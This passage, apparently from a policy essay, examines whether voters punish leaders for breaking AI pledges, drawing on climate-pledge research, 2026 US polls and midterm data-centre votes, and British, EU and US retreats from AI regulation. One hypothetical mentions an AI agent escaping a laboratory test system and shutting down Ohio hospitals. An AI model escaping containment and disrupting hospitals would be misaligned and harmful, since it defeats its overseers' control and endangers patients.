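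In Melnick's model, voters do not object to a broken promise in itself. They treat the pledge and the results as separate clues to the leader's character, so the model has no inconsistency cost. Adding one could make pledges informative again, but only if it outweighed the votes a leader wins by sounding ambitious.

Those votes could also make a clear AI pledge less credible. In the earlier example, an insincere leader stayed silent because the expected penalty of 4 exceeded the 3 she would gain from her rival's trust. If the pledge also won her support at home worth 2, she would make it. More publicity makes voters more likely to see a breach, but it also raises the reward for making the promise. If the reward grows faster than the expected penalty, publicity makes insincere pledges more attractive. AI summits may have this effect, because leaders sign declarations in front of cameras and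 few people report on what happens to them a year later.

Some evidence suggests that climate pledges are more informative than Melnick's model implies. Christine Clark, in *Will Paris Succeed?*, describes a study in *Nature Climate Change* which found that the countries with the boldest pledges were also the most likely to achieve them, with Europe in the lead. According to Brookings, the Washington research institute, the study relied on the judgement of experts who know their own governments' policy processes, so it measured expected rather than actual compliance. It also compared countries, not individual leaders, so a bold European pledge may show that Europe has strong climate institutions without showing whether a particular prime minister means what she says.

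### How AI differs from climate

Climate pledges usually contain a number, which makes it simple for journalists to test whether governments are keeping them. In 2021, for example, the United States promised to reduce its net emissions to 50–52 per cent below their 2005 level in 2030. Casler and colleagues looked for signs that journalists apply such tests in 94,858 fifteen-second segments about climate change, which CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and BBC News broadcast between 2009 and 2020. They counted how often a segment used words such as "target", "pledge", "fail", "meet" or "track", which can be used to distinguish governments that are keeping up from those that are not. Segments that mentioned Paris were about 10 percentage points more likely to use one of these words. The difference was 15 points on the BBC and 4 on Fox News.

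Part of this result is almost automatic, because it is hard to describe the Paris Agreement without words like "pledge" and "target". One segment that Casler and colleagues counted was about President Trump keeping his campaign promise to leave the agreement. However, they got similar results with thousands of other word lists, and a clear target plausibly makes reporting clearer.

The AI declarations give journalists few specific targets to check. Governments could promise to report a serious incident within 72 hours, or to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A computing threshold would be easier to check than to design well, because developers can use better methods to build a dangerous model with less computing power. Some AI promises can be as clear as any emissions target without a number, such as "We will never let an AI system launch a nuclear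 weapon."

Vague pledges can also produce flattering compliance records. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) write in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* that ambiguity encourages states to pledge cautiously, and that these states then comply more often. Tørstad and Wiborg add that some states with ambiguous targets would promise more if there were less ambiguity.

Climate has a much larger advantage over AI in monitoring. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions, and the European Union maintains a public database of emissions worldwide. The Paris Agreement also requires governments to report their progress every two years, and they submitted the first reports in December 2024. All three of Casler and colleagues' experiments relied on similar information. Respondents learned either from independent monitors whether the president would meet the target or from the candidates whether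 they intended to.

Respondents in the 2024 experiment felt poorly informed even when they saw the monitors' verdict. Asked whether they had enough information to tell if the United States would reach its goal, they gave an average rating of 0.32 out of 1 without the verdict and 0.39 with it. Voters would presumably feel less sure about an AI pledge that no outsider can check. An independent body with access to the companies could verify a promise to test models before release, but probably not one about military systems.

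The third difference is that American voters already know where their parties stand on climate change, while party positions on AI are much less settled. If Chaudoin is right, this could make a broken AI promise more damaging, because more voters would lack a firm view of the policy when judging the leader. But settled positions also create groups of voters who care whether a pledge is kept. Nearly all of the electoral penalty for rejecting the Paris pledge came from Democrats, and a Democratic candidate who rejects it gives her primary opponents an obvious line of attack. No party's voters are yet a similar source of opposition on AI, so a president might break a pledge without anyone seeing much advantage in criticizing it.

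Leaders can also avoid a penalty from their own supporters for breaking a pledge if those supporters already oppose it. Trump campaigned against the Paris Agreement, so when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave it, he fulfilled a campaign promise by abandoning a national commitment. He announced withdrawal again after winning the 2024 election. An AI pledge would be vulnerable in the same way as soon as one party campaigned against it.

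## What voters want on AI and how much it affects their vote

A leader loses votes for breaking an AI pledge only if people object to what she has done and care enough to let it affect their vote. Polls on AI policy are indirect evidence of whether people would object, because pollsters ask which rules people want, not how they would treat a leader who broke a promise. Those preferences still matter, because someone who wanted the promised policy has a reason to resent the breach, while someone who thought the promise was a mistake may be relieved. Chaudoin's work on trade suggests that people with firm views either way care little about the promise itself.

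### Safety and the wish to lead

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, put the government or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. Government control and international rules were each favoured by only about three points. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and people on the left and right shared it. The British also preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference between international and national ones. An American president who broke an international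 AI pledge might therefore placate many voters by signing a safety law at home.

Many Americans also want their country to lead the world in AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 per cent called this extremely or very important and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. The share calling it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent), and more than twice as high among people over 65 as among those under 30. Only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. Many people would therefore be ready to believe a president who said she had to break an AI pledge so that the country could catch up.

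Pollsters have also asked people to choose between AI safety and the American lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. In March 2025, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules that made American companies less competitive and for keeping the American lead. Swartz gives no exact percentages for either choice, so it is hard to know how large the majorities were.

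Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study by the research institute RAND. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important, but they preferred to have multinational and public-private partnerships, rather than the US government, manage the most powerful systems.

Support for safety looks stronger when the question leaves China out. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards that might slow development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Who sponsors a poll matters as well. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American technological leadership. The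 Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, paid for that poll.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, tested the effect of wording in June 2026 with an online panel of 1,007 likely voters. When the alternative was no regulation, 78 per cent chose mandatory safety standards. Support for federal oversight fell to 59 per cent when the question was simply whether the government should test the most capable models for national security. Similarly, 57 per cent preferred a local ban on data centres to having them with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban to having them with safety rules.

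A president who wanted to abandon an AI pledge would be unwise to announce that the United States was dropping its AI safeguards, since voters overwhelmingly reject having none. But many of the same voters might accept her replacing a promise to China with a milder American standard.

### How much AI weighs in the vote

Estimates of how many Americans vote on AI range from 1 per cent to more than half, depending on the question. In June, 1 per cent of voters chose AI from a list of 16 issues as the biggest facing the country (Echelon Insights, 2026). In October, 3 per cent of voters in an NBC News poll named AI data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the midterm elections on 3 November, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills,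 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor.

| Poll | Question | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | AI, 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres, 3% | Cost of living, the most common answer |
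| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Among the most important issues in your vote | AI, 35% | Economy, 85%; Iran war, 64% |
| Gallup, October, in EconoTimes | Extremely important to your vote for Congress | Data-centre construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |
| Cygnal, November, in Mills | What drove your vote | AI, 1% | Every other option scored higher |
| Exit polls, November, in CBS News | How big a factor in your vote | Data centres a major factor, over half | Other issues mattered more |

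These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a voter can call ten issues important but has to weigh them all in a single vote for Congress. When pollsters ask voters to pick one issue, few name AI, even if the question is open-ended. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in July what they would most like candidates to discuss. The economy drew 29 per cent of answers, foreign policy 4 per cent, and AI too few to make the published list.

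The estimated penalty depends heavily on which of the two kinds of question is used. Suppose that a broken AI pledge turned 12 per cent of voters against the president's handling of it, as in the 2014 experiment on broken promises to stay out of a war. If it changed votes only among the 3 per cent who put AI data centres first, and they reacted like everyone else, she would lose about 0.4 per cent of the vote. If it changed votes among all of the 35 per cent who listed AI as important, she would lose about 4 per cent, which is enough to decide most presidential elections. The loss would probably be much closer to 0.4 per cent, because most of the 35 per cent cared more about other issues. It could be somewhat higher than that, because people who put AI first may react more strongly than average.

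Voters sometimes put foreign affairs high on their list. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the Iran war ranked with the economy and healthcare among voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. But a war brings casualties and higher petrol prices, and fills the news for months. A government's failure to warn China about an AI accident has no comparable effect on its own citizens.

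A leader must also expect the voters' penalty for it to restrain her, and her advisers help form that expectation. In Punchbowl News' April 2026 survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff thought AI and data centres would be among voters' three most important issues in November, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. Some have presumably changed their minds since the election.

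British voters seem readier to side with an international AI pledge, since they preferred international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, but there is little sign that it would affect their vote. Ipsos asks Britons every month to name the most important issues facing the country, without giving them a list. Immigration, the economy and the health service dominated the answers in 2025, and AI did not reach the top ten. A British prime minister is easier to remove between elections than a president, because her own MPs can do it. But they would do so over a broken AI pledge only if they cared about the breach or found it a convenient reason.

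### The data centre votes

Americans did vote on AI when it threatened to raise their bills. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures affecting data centres, and Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of them (Reason counts 39). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

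Candidates noticed what voters wanted on AI. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that groups which spent heavily on behalf of the AI industry struggled to turn the money into victories.

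It is less clear that the issue moved many votes between candidates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but the exit poll came from Climate Power, a campaign group. In CBS News' exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason* magazine suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with no contrast to draw.

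The ballot measures also made it unusually easy to express an opinion, because a Republican in Ohio could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Voters can't vote separately on an AI pledge, so someone who resents a president's broken promise to China has to weigh it against everything else about the president and her opponent.

These voters also did not punish anyone for breaking their word. They were worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, so their votes are not evidence of an audience cost. A breach of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons would not raise electricity bills or involve local construction that would remind people of it.

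The votes do show how quickly AI can become a political issue, since hardly anyone was campaigning on data centres two years earlier. Some of the anger was about more than bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A leader could face that anger if an accident at home exposed a broken pledge. If an American AI agent escaped from a laboratory's test system, the White House kept quiet, and the agent later shut down hospitals in Ohio, the president might well lose the state. But Ohioans would mostly be punishing her for the hospitals and the cover-up, rather than for breaking a promise to China.

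### Opposition parties, the press and legislatures

Few voters read AI declarations, so most will hear about a breach only if someone who benefits from publicising it does so, most obviously the opposition. In *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), Schultz modelled an opposition party that wants to win office and knows more than voters about whether the government's threats are sincere. If the government is bluffing, the opposition gains by speaking against the threat, because it will look wise when the bluff fails. It does better to support a government that is ready to fight and likely to win. A rival can therefore learn from the opposition's reaction, and a government that expects to be contradicted is less likely to bluff.

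Opposition support may also make a promise more credible. An opposition party that endorses an AI pledge can later attack a breach without contradicting itself, and is less likely to repudiate the pledge if it takes office. A party that called the pledge a gift to China would struggle to criticize the president for breaking it. A rival government therefore has reason to note how the opposition responds when the pledge is signed.

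A Democrat who accused a Republican president of failing to warn Beijing about an accident would invite the reply that she cared more about China than about American secrets. She would be safer accusing him of hiding the accident from Americans. That charge could hurt him badly if the accident was frightening enough, but a breach that harmed nobody at home would give her little to criticize.

Neither party has yet won broad agreement on AI policy. When Daniller and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on the subject, 22 per cent chose the Democrats, 23 per cent the Republicans and 51 per cent neither. On the other 11 subjects in the survey, no more than 33 per cent chose neither. An opposition party might see a chance to win these people over, but a voter who trusts neither party on AI has no particular reason to believe one when it accuses the other of breaking a pledge.

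Slantchev argues that voters need a source the leader does not control, but that source should also be independent of the leader's opponents. An opposition that condemns everything the president does gives voters little information when it condemns a broken pledge. A press that neither side controls can help, for example by publishing a leaked memo or interviewing the official who should have sent the warning. But many Americans now choose news outlets that share their politics, so the president's supporters may never see the memo, or may dismiss it.

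In *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places* (2014), Potter and Baum argued that leaders can bind themselves publicly only if their country has both opposition politicians willing to expose them and media that reach most of the public. They expected more exposure in countries with more parties, and found that a country's rivals were less likely to answer force with force when it had many parties and wide access to media. The United States has plenty of media but only two large parties. If both wanted an AI weapon that a president had promised not to build, neither would have much reason to object when the president broke the promise. In Germany, a smaller party might gain recognition by objecting to a similar reversal.

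A legislature can make trouble for a leader even if most voters are not paying attention. Democrats won control of Congress in November, Chow reports, so from January their committee chairs will be able to summon officials and ask whether the incident channel with China exists. Kriner and Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2014), examined more than fifty years of congressional investigations and found that more hearings lowered the president's approval. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme that breaks a pledge. Claiming that the president had broken the law would be harder, because the AI statements are neither treaties nor statutes.

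Politicians may fear voters more than the salience polls justify. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo report an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they expected that defying public opinion would hurt them badly politically. War is far more prominent than AI policy, especially in Israel, so a leader might not be as cautious about an AI pledge.

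### When keeping the promise costs votes

Voters can also punish a leader for keeping her word if doing so helps a rival. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), Yeung and Quek asked 850 Americans in August 2018 about a proposal to remove import limits that would benefit both the United States and its trading partner. Telling some respondents that the partner would gain significantly more lowered support by 0.71 on a seven-point scale when the partner was China, but by only 0.29 when it was an unnamed country. Support for a deal that favoured China was especially low among Americans who believed in supporting their country even when it was wrong, averaging 2.76 on a scale from 0 to 6.

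An opponent could describe almost any AI pledge in the same way. If the United States is ahead, it gives up more than China does under a mutual promise of restraint. If China is ahead, as more Americans believe, the promise could stop the United States from catching up. Schweinberger found in 2022 that accusing China of breaking its trade promises reduced Americans' support for trade with China, so a critic of an AI agreement could make that accusation too.

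The loss from keeping a pledge adds to the temptation to break it. In the earlier example, a leader who would gain 2 from a breach and expected a penalty of 4 kept her word. If she also lost 3 at home by keeping it, she would do better to break it, because gaining 2 and avoiding a loss of 3 would outweigh the penalty of 4. A leader who foresaw this would not have made the promise. The danger of a breach is therefore greatest when the public turns against the rival after the leader signs, or when she inherits the pledge from a predecessor.

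The polls on AI are somewhat reassuring, since the majority in Change Research's survey accepted the risk of falling behind China. But those voters were choosing rules for American companies, not judging a promise to Beijing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while 55 per cent supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it. Support for coordinating with China would probably be lower. Among Republicans, 72 per cent wanted controls on AI exports to adversaries, and some of them might also count a detailed warning about an American AI accident as an export.

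Mattes and Weeks found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) that Americans tolerated conciliatory gestures more from a hawkish president than from a dovish one, presumably because they trusted the hawk not to give too much away. Trump could probably share information about AI incidents with Xi and face less backlash at home than a Democrat would. A Democratic successor might find an agreement to do so harder to defend, even if they wanted to keep it more than he did.

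Reciprocity also increases public support. In later experiments on the tariff dispute, between 67 and 72 per cent of Americans supported lowering tariffs on China after China had lowered its own. Support dropped sharply when the United States moved first and China gave less in return. Americans can compare the two countries' tariffs, but they cannot see how many AI accidents China has had or how many it has reported. A president who faithfully shares American incidents will therefore struggle to prove that she is getting as much in return.

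## How leaders back away from AI pledges and what it has cost them

A leader who drops an AI pledge has some control over the political damage. She chooses when to do it, how to explain it and what policy to offer instead, and she can prepare the public before anyone accuses her of breaking her word. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) showed that presidents can change the size of an audience cost through rhetoric alone, before any fighting begins. Other researchers have tested what a leader can do after deciding to retreat.

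### Making a retreat cheaper

New information is probably the most familiar excuse. In Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment, reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), the president always threatened force and then backed down. He lost less approval if he explained that new information had changed the situation. Levy and colleagues tested the same excuse in their own experiment, and it almost eliminated the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict.

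A leader can make this kind of excuse without citing secret intelligence. A government that promised in 2024 to regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could truthfully say two years later that computing power was no longer a good indicator of danger, whether or not it had ever meant to pass the law.

A leader can also substitute a milder policy for the one she promised. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, found that leaders who threaten military force and then impose sanctions instead lose less support than leaders who make such threats and then do nothing. Tingley and Tomz's results on half-kept climate promises are consistent with this. A government that had promised a binding law on the most powerful AI models could similarly give more money to an institute that tests them instead. Substitution is harder when the promise is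 absolute. A government can't half keep a promise never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, although it could insist that its system only makes recommendations.

Some leaders deny that they have broken anything. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that governments accused of violating international law try to protect four parts of their image: morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A government accused of hiding an AI accident from a rival could say that nobody was hurt, that its engineers fixed the fault within hours, that the agreement did not cover such accidents, or that it was protecting its own citizens' secrets, and it could easily combine all four defenses.

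*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2026) describes later experiments in which the political damage from a violation depended on both the evidence and the argument that followed. International organisations could weaken the effect of some government messages, but they had less success when the government disputed the law or pleaded special circumstances. The results were similar for American citizens and for diplomats from around the world, so professional experience seems to offer little protection against these messages. Disputing a breach of an AI declaration would be even easier for a government, since no organisation is responsible for ruling on these declarations.

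Party loyalty gives leaders who back down less protection than one might expect. In *Is There a Trump Effect*, both Republicans and Democrats punished Trump for empty threats, though voters accepted the justification that backing down was in America's interest. Loyalty may matter more in an election, as it did for the imaginary candidates who rejected the Paris climate pledge.

#### Blaming the other side

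A leader who leaves an agreement often says that the other country cheated first. Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, tested how such accusations affect the public. In November 2020 she asked 4,181 people in the United States and China whether their country should sign a new trade agreement. Some read that the other country had a history of keeping its trade promises, some read that it had a history of breaking them, and some read nothing about its record. Everyone read that the other country had pledged to honour the new agreement.

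On a scale from −3 to +3, Americans' average support for an agreement with China was about 1.1 when they read nothing about China's record of keeping promises, and about −0.1 when they read that it had broken them. A good record raised support much less than a bad one lowered it. Schweinberger then asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposed trade agreements. Among Americans, a partner's broken promises on military affairs or human rights reduced support for a proposal almost as much as broken promises on trade.

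An American president who wanted to leave an AI agreement with China might therefore not need evidence that China had cheated on AI. An old complaint about tariffs or warships could partly justify leaving. But Schweinberger measured support for signing an agreement, not approval of a leader who leaves one. Casler and colleagues tested something closer to that and found that other countries' failure to meet their climate targets was a weak excuse.

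#### What the opponent does

*Untying Hands*, Quek's study of how leaders can back out of commitments they made in a crisis, found that the opponent's actions can also reduce the audience costs of retreating. Barack Obama's retreat over Syria in 2013 is a plausible example. Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and he prepared air strikes after a gas attack near Damascus that August. He put them off when Syria agreed, under a Russian plan, to give up its chemical weapons. About two-thirds of Americans approved of the delay in a Pew survey that September. Many of them had opposed the strikes all along and may have welcomed the delay whatever Syria did, but the concession allowed Obama to show that his threat had achieved something.

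Quek's work concerns leaders who back down from threats. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent excuse would be a hostile act by the rival, such as fielding an AI weapon that both sides had renounced. If the finding also applies to these promises, a rival has some influence over the penalty that discourages a leader from breaking one. China, for example, could deprive a US president of one of the better excuses by keeping its own promises where Americans can see it.

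#### Excuses and credibility

A rival who expects excuses will expect a smaller penalty for breaking a pledge. In the earlier example of a clear pledge, an insincere leader stayed silent because the expected penalty of 4 exceeded the 3 she would gain from being believed. If she thinks an excuse will halve the penalty to 2, she does better to make the pledge and break it. The other leader in the example, who would gain 2 from a breach, would then have no clear reason to keep her word.

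### Britain's promised AI law

Britain is the best-documented case of a government backing away from an AI promise. In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a very large majority, so it had the votes to pass such a law, but by December 2026 it had not introduced one.

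Labour made this promise to British voters rather than to another country, so any penalty for breaking it is not strictly an audience cost. It is still useful evidence, because voters have more reason to resent a broken promise to themselves than one to foreigners. If a government loses nothing by breaking a promise to its own voters, it probably has little to fear from breaking one to another country.

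The table gives the main steps under Keir Starmer, Labour's first prime minister after the election.

| Date | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Said in the King's Speech, which sets out the year's legislation, that it would "seek to establish" suitable rules, but listed no AI bill | Technology reporters noticed the omission |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would come in 2025 | Critics had a date to hold him to |
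| February 2025 | Held the bill back, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration | A Conservative peer reintroduced an AI bill of his own in March |
| June 2025 | Put the bill off for at least another year, planning a wider one that would also cover copyright | By December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules |

Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, but the government had never said it would sign, so any support Starmer lost over it was a reaction to the policy rather than to a broken promise.

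#### Starmer's unpopularity

Starmer became extremely unpopular over the same period. In a September 2025 Ipsos poll, 13 per cent of Britons were satisfied with him and 79 per cent were dissatisfied, the worst figures the firm had recorded for a prime minister. The table is not evidence that the AI delays contributed to this.

There is very little evidence that Starmer lost public support by backing away from AI legislation. The British public did want AI laws. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. But AI was not among the public's main concerns, and complaints about Starmer were mostly about living costs, immigration and public services.

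Voters put far more pressure on the government to restore winter fuel payments than to bring forward its delayed AI bill. In July 2024 ministers announced that most pensioners would lose the annual payment, which helps with heating bills. Labour politicians heard about it constantly from voters, and in June 2025, after poor local elections, the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it. Within days of that announcement, the press also reported that the AI bill was at least a year away.

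A dispute over AI and copyright did hurt the government in this period. Musicians, writers and film-makers feared that AI companies would train models on their work without paying. They had incomes to protect, a data bill already in Parliament that their allies could amend, and famous supporters such as Elton John and Paul McCartney. The House of Lords defeated the government over this several times in the spring of 2025. By contrast, no one could point to a loss caused by the missing safety law, and there was no text for its supporters in Parliament to amend.

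#### A promise that did cost a party dearly

Broken election promises can badly damage a British party. Before the 2010 election, Liberal Democrat candidates signed a pledge to vote against any increase in university tuition fees, many of them in front of cameras. The party then entered a coalition government, and that December about half of its MPs voted to let fees almost treble. The party fell from 57 seats in 2010 to eight in 2015.

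The broken fees pledge was only part of the reason for the Liberal Democrats' collapse. Many left-leaning voters had deserted the party as soon as it went into government with the Conservatives, and its poll ratings were already low before the vote. But Labour's AI promise lacks almost all the features that made breaking the fees pledge so damaging. The fees pledge was easy to remember, a large and vocal group stood to lose money, and it was broken on a known evening, in a vote with a published record of how each MP voted. Labour's manifesto gave no date for the AI law, and the next election need not take place until 2029, so ministers can still say that the law may come.

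### Burnham and human control

The *Guardian* reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's planned safety law had lapsed by the time he left office. Andy Burnham inherited the promise when he replaced Starmer that July. Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester in 2024 and did not stand for Parliament on the manifesto, so he can treat the promise as someone else's a little more easily.

Burnham began by abolishing the technology department and scattering its work across the government, while naming the cost of living, regional power and social care as his priorities (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He faced questions about the decision the same day (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). An urgent question in the Lords put ministers under pressure to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions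 Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). In September, ministers were still admitting that parts of the old department had not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The decision caused real political trouble, but critics complained about disorganisation rather than a broken promise.

#### Pressure from his own side

Demand for a law grew in September, much of it from Labour. UnHerd (2026) reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The next day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sobel had told PoliticsHome readers that the bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. Another PoliticsHome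 article, *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), turned Burnham's by-election slogan, "For Us", into a question about whom technology was working for.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) neither repeated nor dropped the manifesto promise, replying a week later that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

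At Labour's party conference, Narayan said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that the country lacked the power supplies and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

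If Narayan was right, the manifesto promise hardly mattered any more because existing law already achieved its aim, but John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is very different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Few voters know enough about copyright to see this, so Narayan's argument may have been safer politically than legally.

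#### The statement of 30 November

In his most important statement on AI, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, and that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants urgent international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

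Outsiders can check each of the steps Burnham set out on AI. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

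He did not announce a law on frontier AI, but he did promise to pass a cyber security bill. It covers essential services such as hospitals and power companies, along with data centres and IT providers, and will make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is substantial, and a government could present it as proof that it is acting on AI, but it does not regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models.

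A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law outright. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds, unlike Burnham, had been elected on the 2024 manifesto.

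Reynolds contradicted the manifesto, since a voluntary arrangement is not "binding regulation", but did not contradict the prime minister. Burnham wants experts to be able to check developers' work, but he called for an international agreement on this and offered companies the institute's help with evaluations. Still, someone who heard only "humans must always retain control" could reasonably have expected a law and may feel misled.

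#### Was there a good reason?

The British government has a plausible case against an AI law. American companies build most of the leading models, and the AI Security Institute tests some of them early because the companies allow it. Constantin notes that officials feared the institute could lose this access if Britain created a new regulator. If the officials are right, a law could leave Britain knowing less about dangerous models than it does now.

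Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union's experience partly supports him, because the large American developers still do business there even though its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But Britain is a much smaller market, and a developer willing to sell a finished model in a country may not be willing to let its government test an unreleased one.

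However, the leading developers were already mostly American when Labour wrote its manifesto, and the party knew that. Since then, the government in Washington had changed, and so had the value of early access. Observers could generously call this new information, or say more harshly that ministers had found the promise inconvenient.

The retreat has so far brought Burnham some awkward questions, critical articles and a dispute with a few of his own MPs. It is too early to see any effect in the polls. The dispute could become more serious if Byrne's committee keeps up the pressure, or if an accident makes the lack of a law look negligent. The government suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and an attack that stopped pensions or benefits would affect far more people than any committee hearing.

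### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission reversed itself more abruptly. In summer 2025, companies asked it to postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. On 4 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months.

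The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was true, but the bodies writing the standards were already running late in July. Campaign groups accused the Commission of weakening citizens' rights, while much of industry welcomed the proposal or wanted it to go further. No commissioner lost office over the proposal. In January 2026 the European Parliament voted down a motion to remove the whole Commission, but that motion was about a trade agreement with South America.

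European citizens cannot vote the Commission out, so this case is poor evidence of whether voters punish broken AI pledges. It does show that leaders may face little trouble after reversing even a plain, public statement about AI within five months, if the people who care about it cannot punish them. As in Britain, the promise was mainly to people and companies at home.

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump fulfilled a campaign promise by revoking President Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. He later brought back a voluntary version of that policy through his own order in June 2026 and the White House Accord that September.

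Trump's party lost control of Congress five weeks after he signed the accord, but few people had voted on AI, and many would have welcomed the accord if they had heard of it. Because Trump moved towards what voters already wanted, his case cannot show how they would treat a president who moved away from it. He also had not promised any foreign government that he would leave AI companies alone.

### How much a few cases can show

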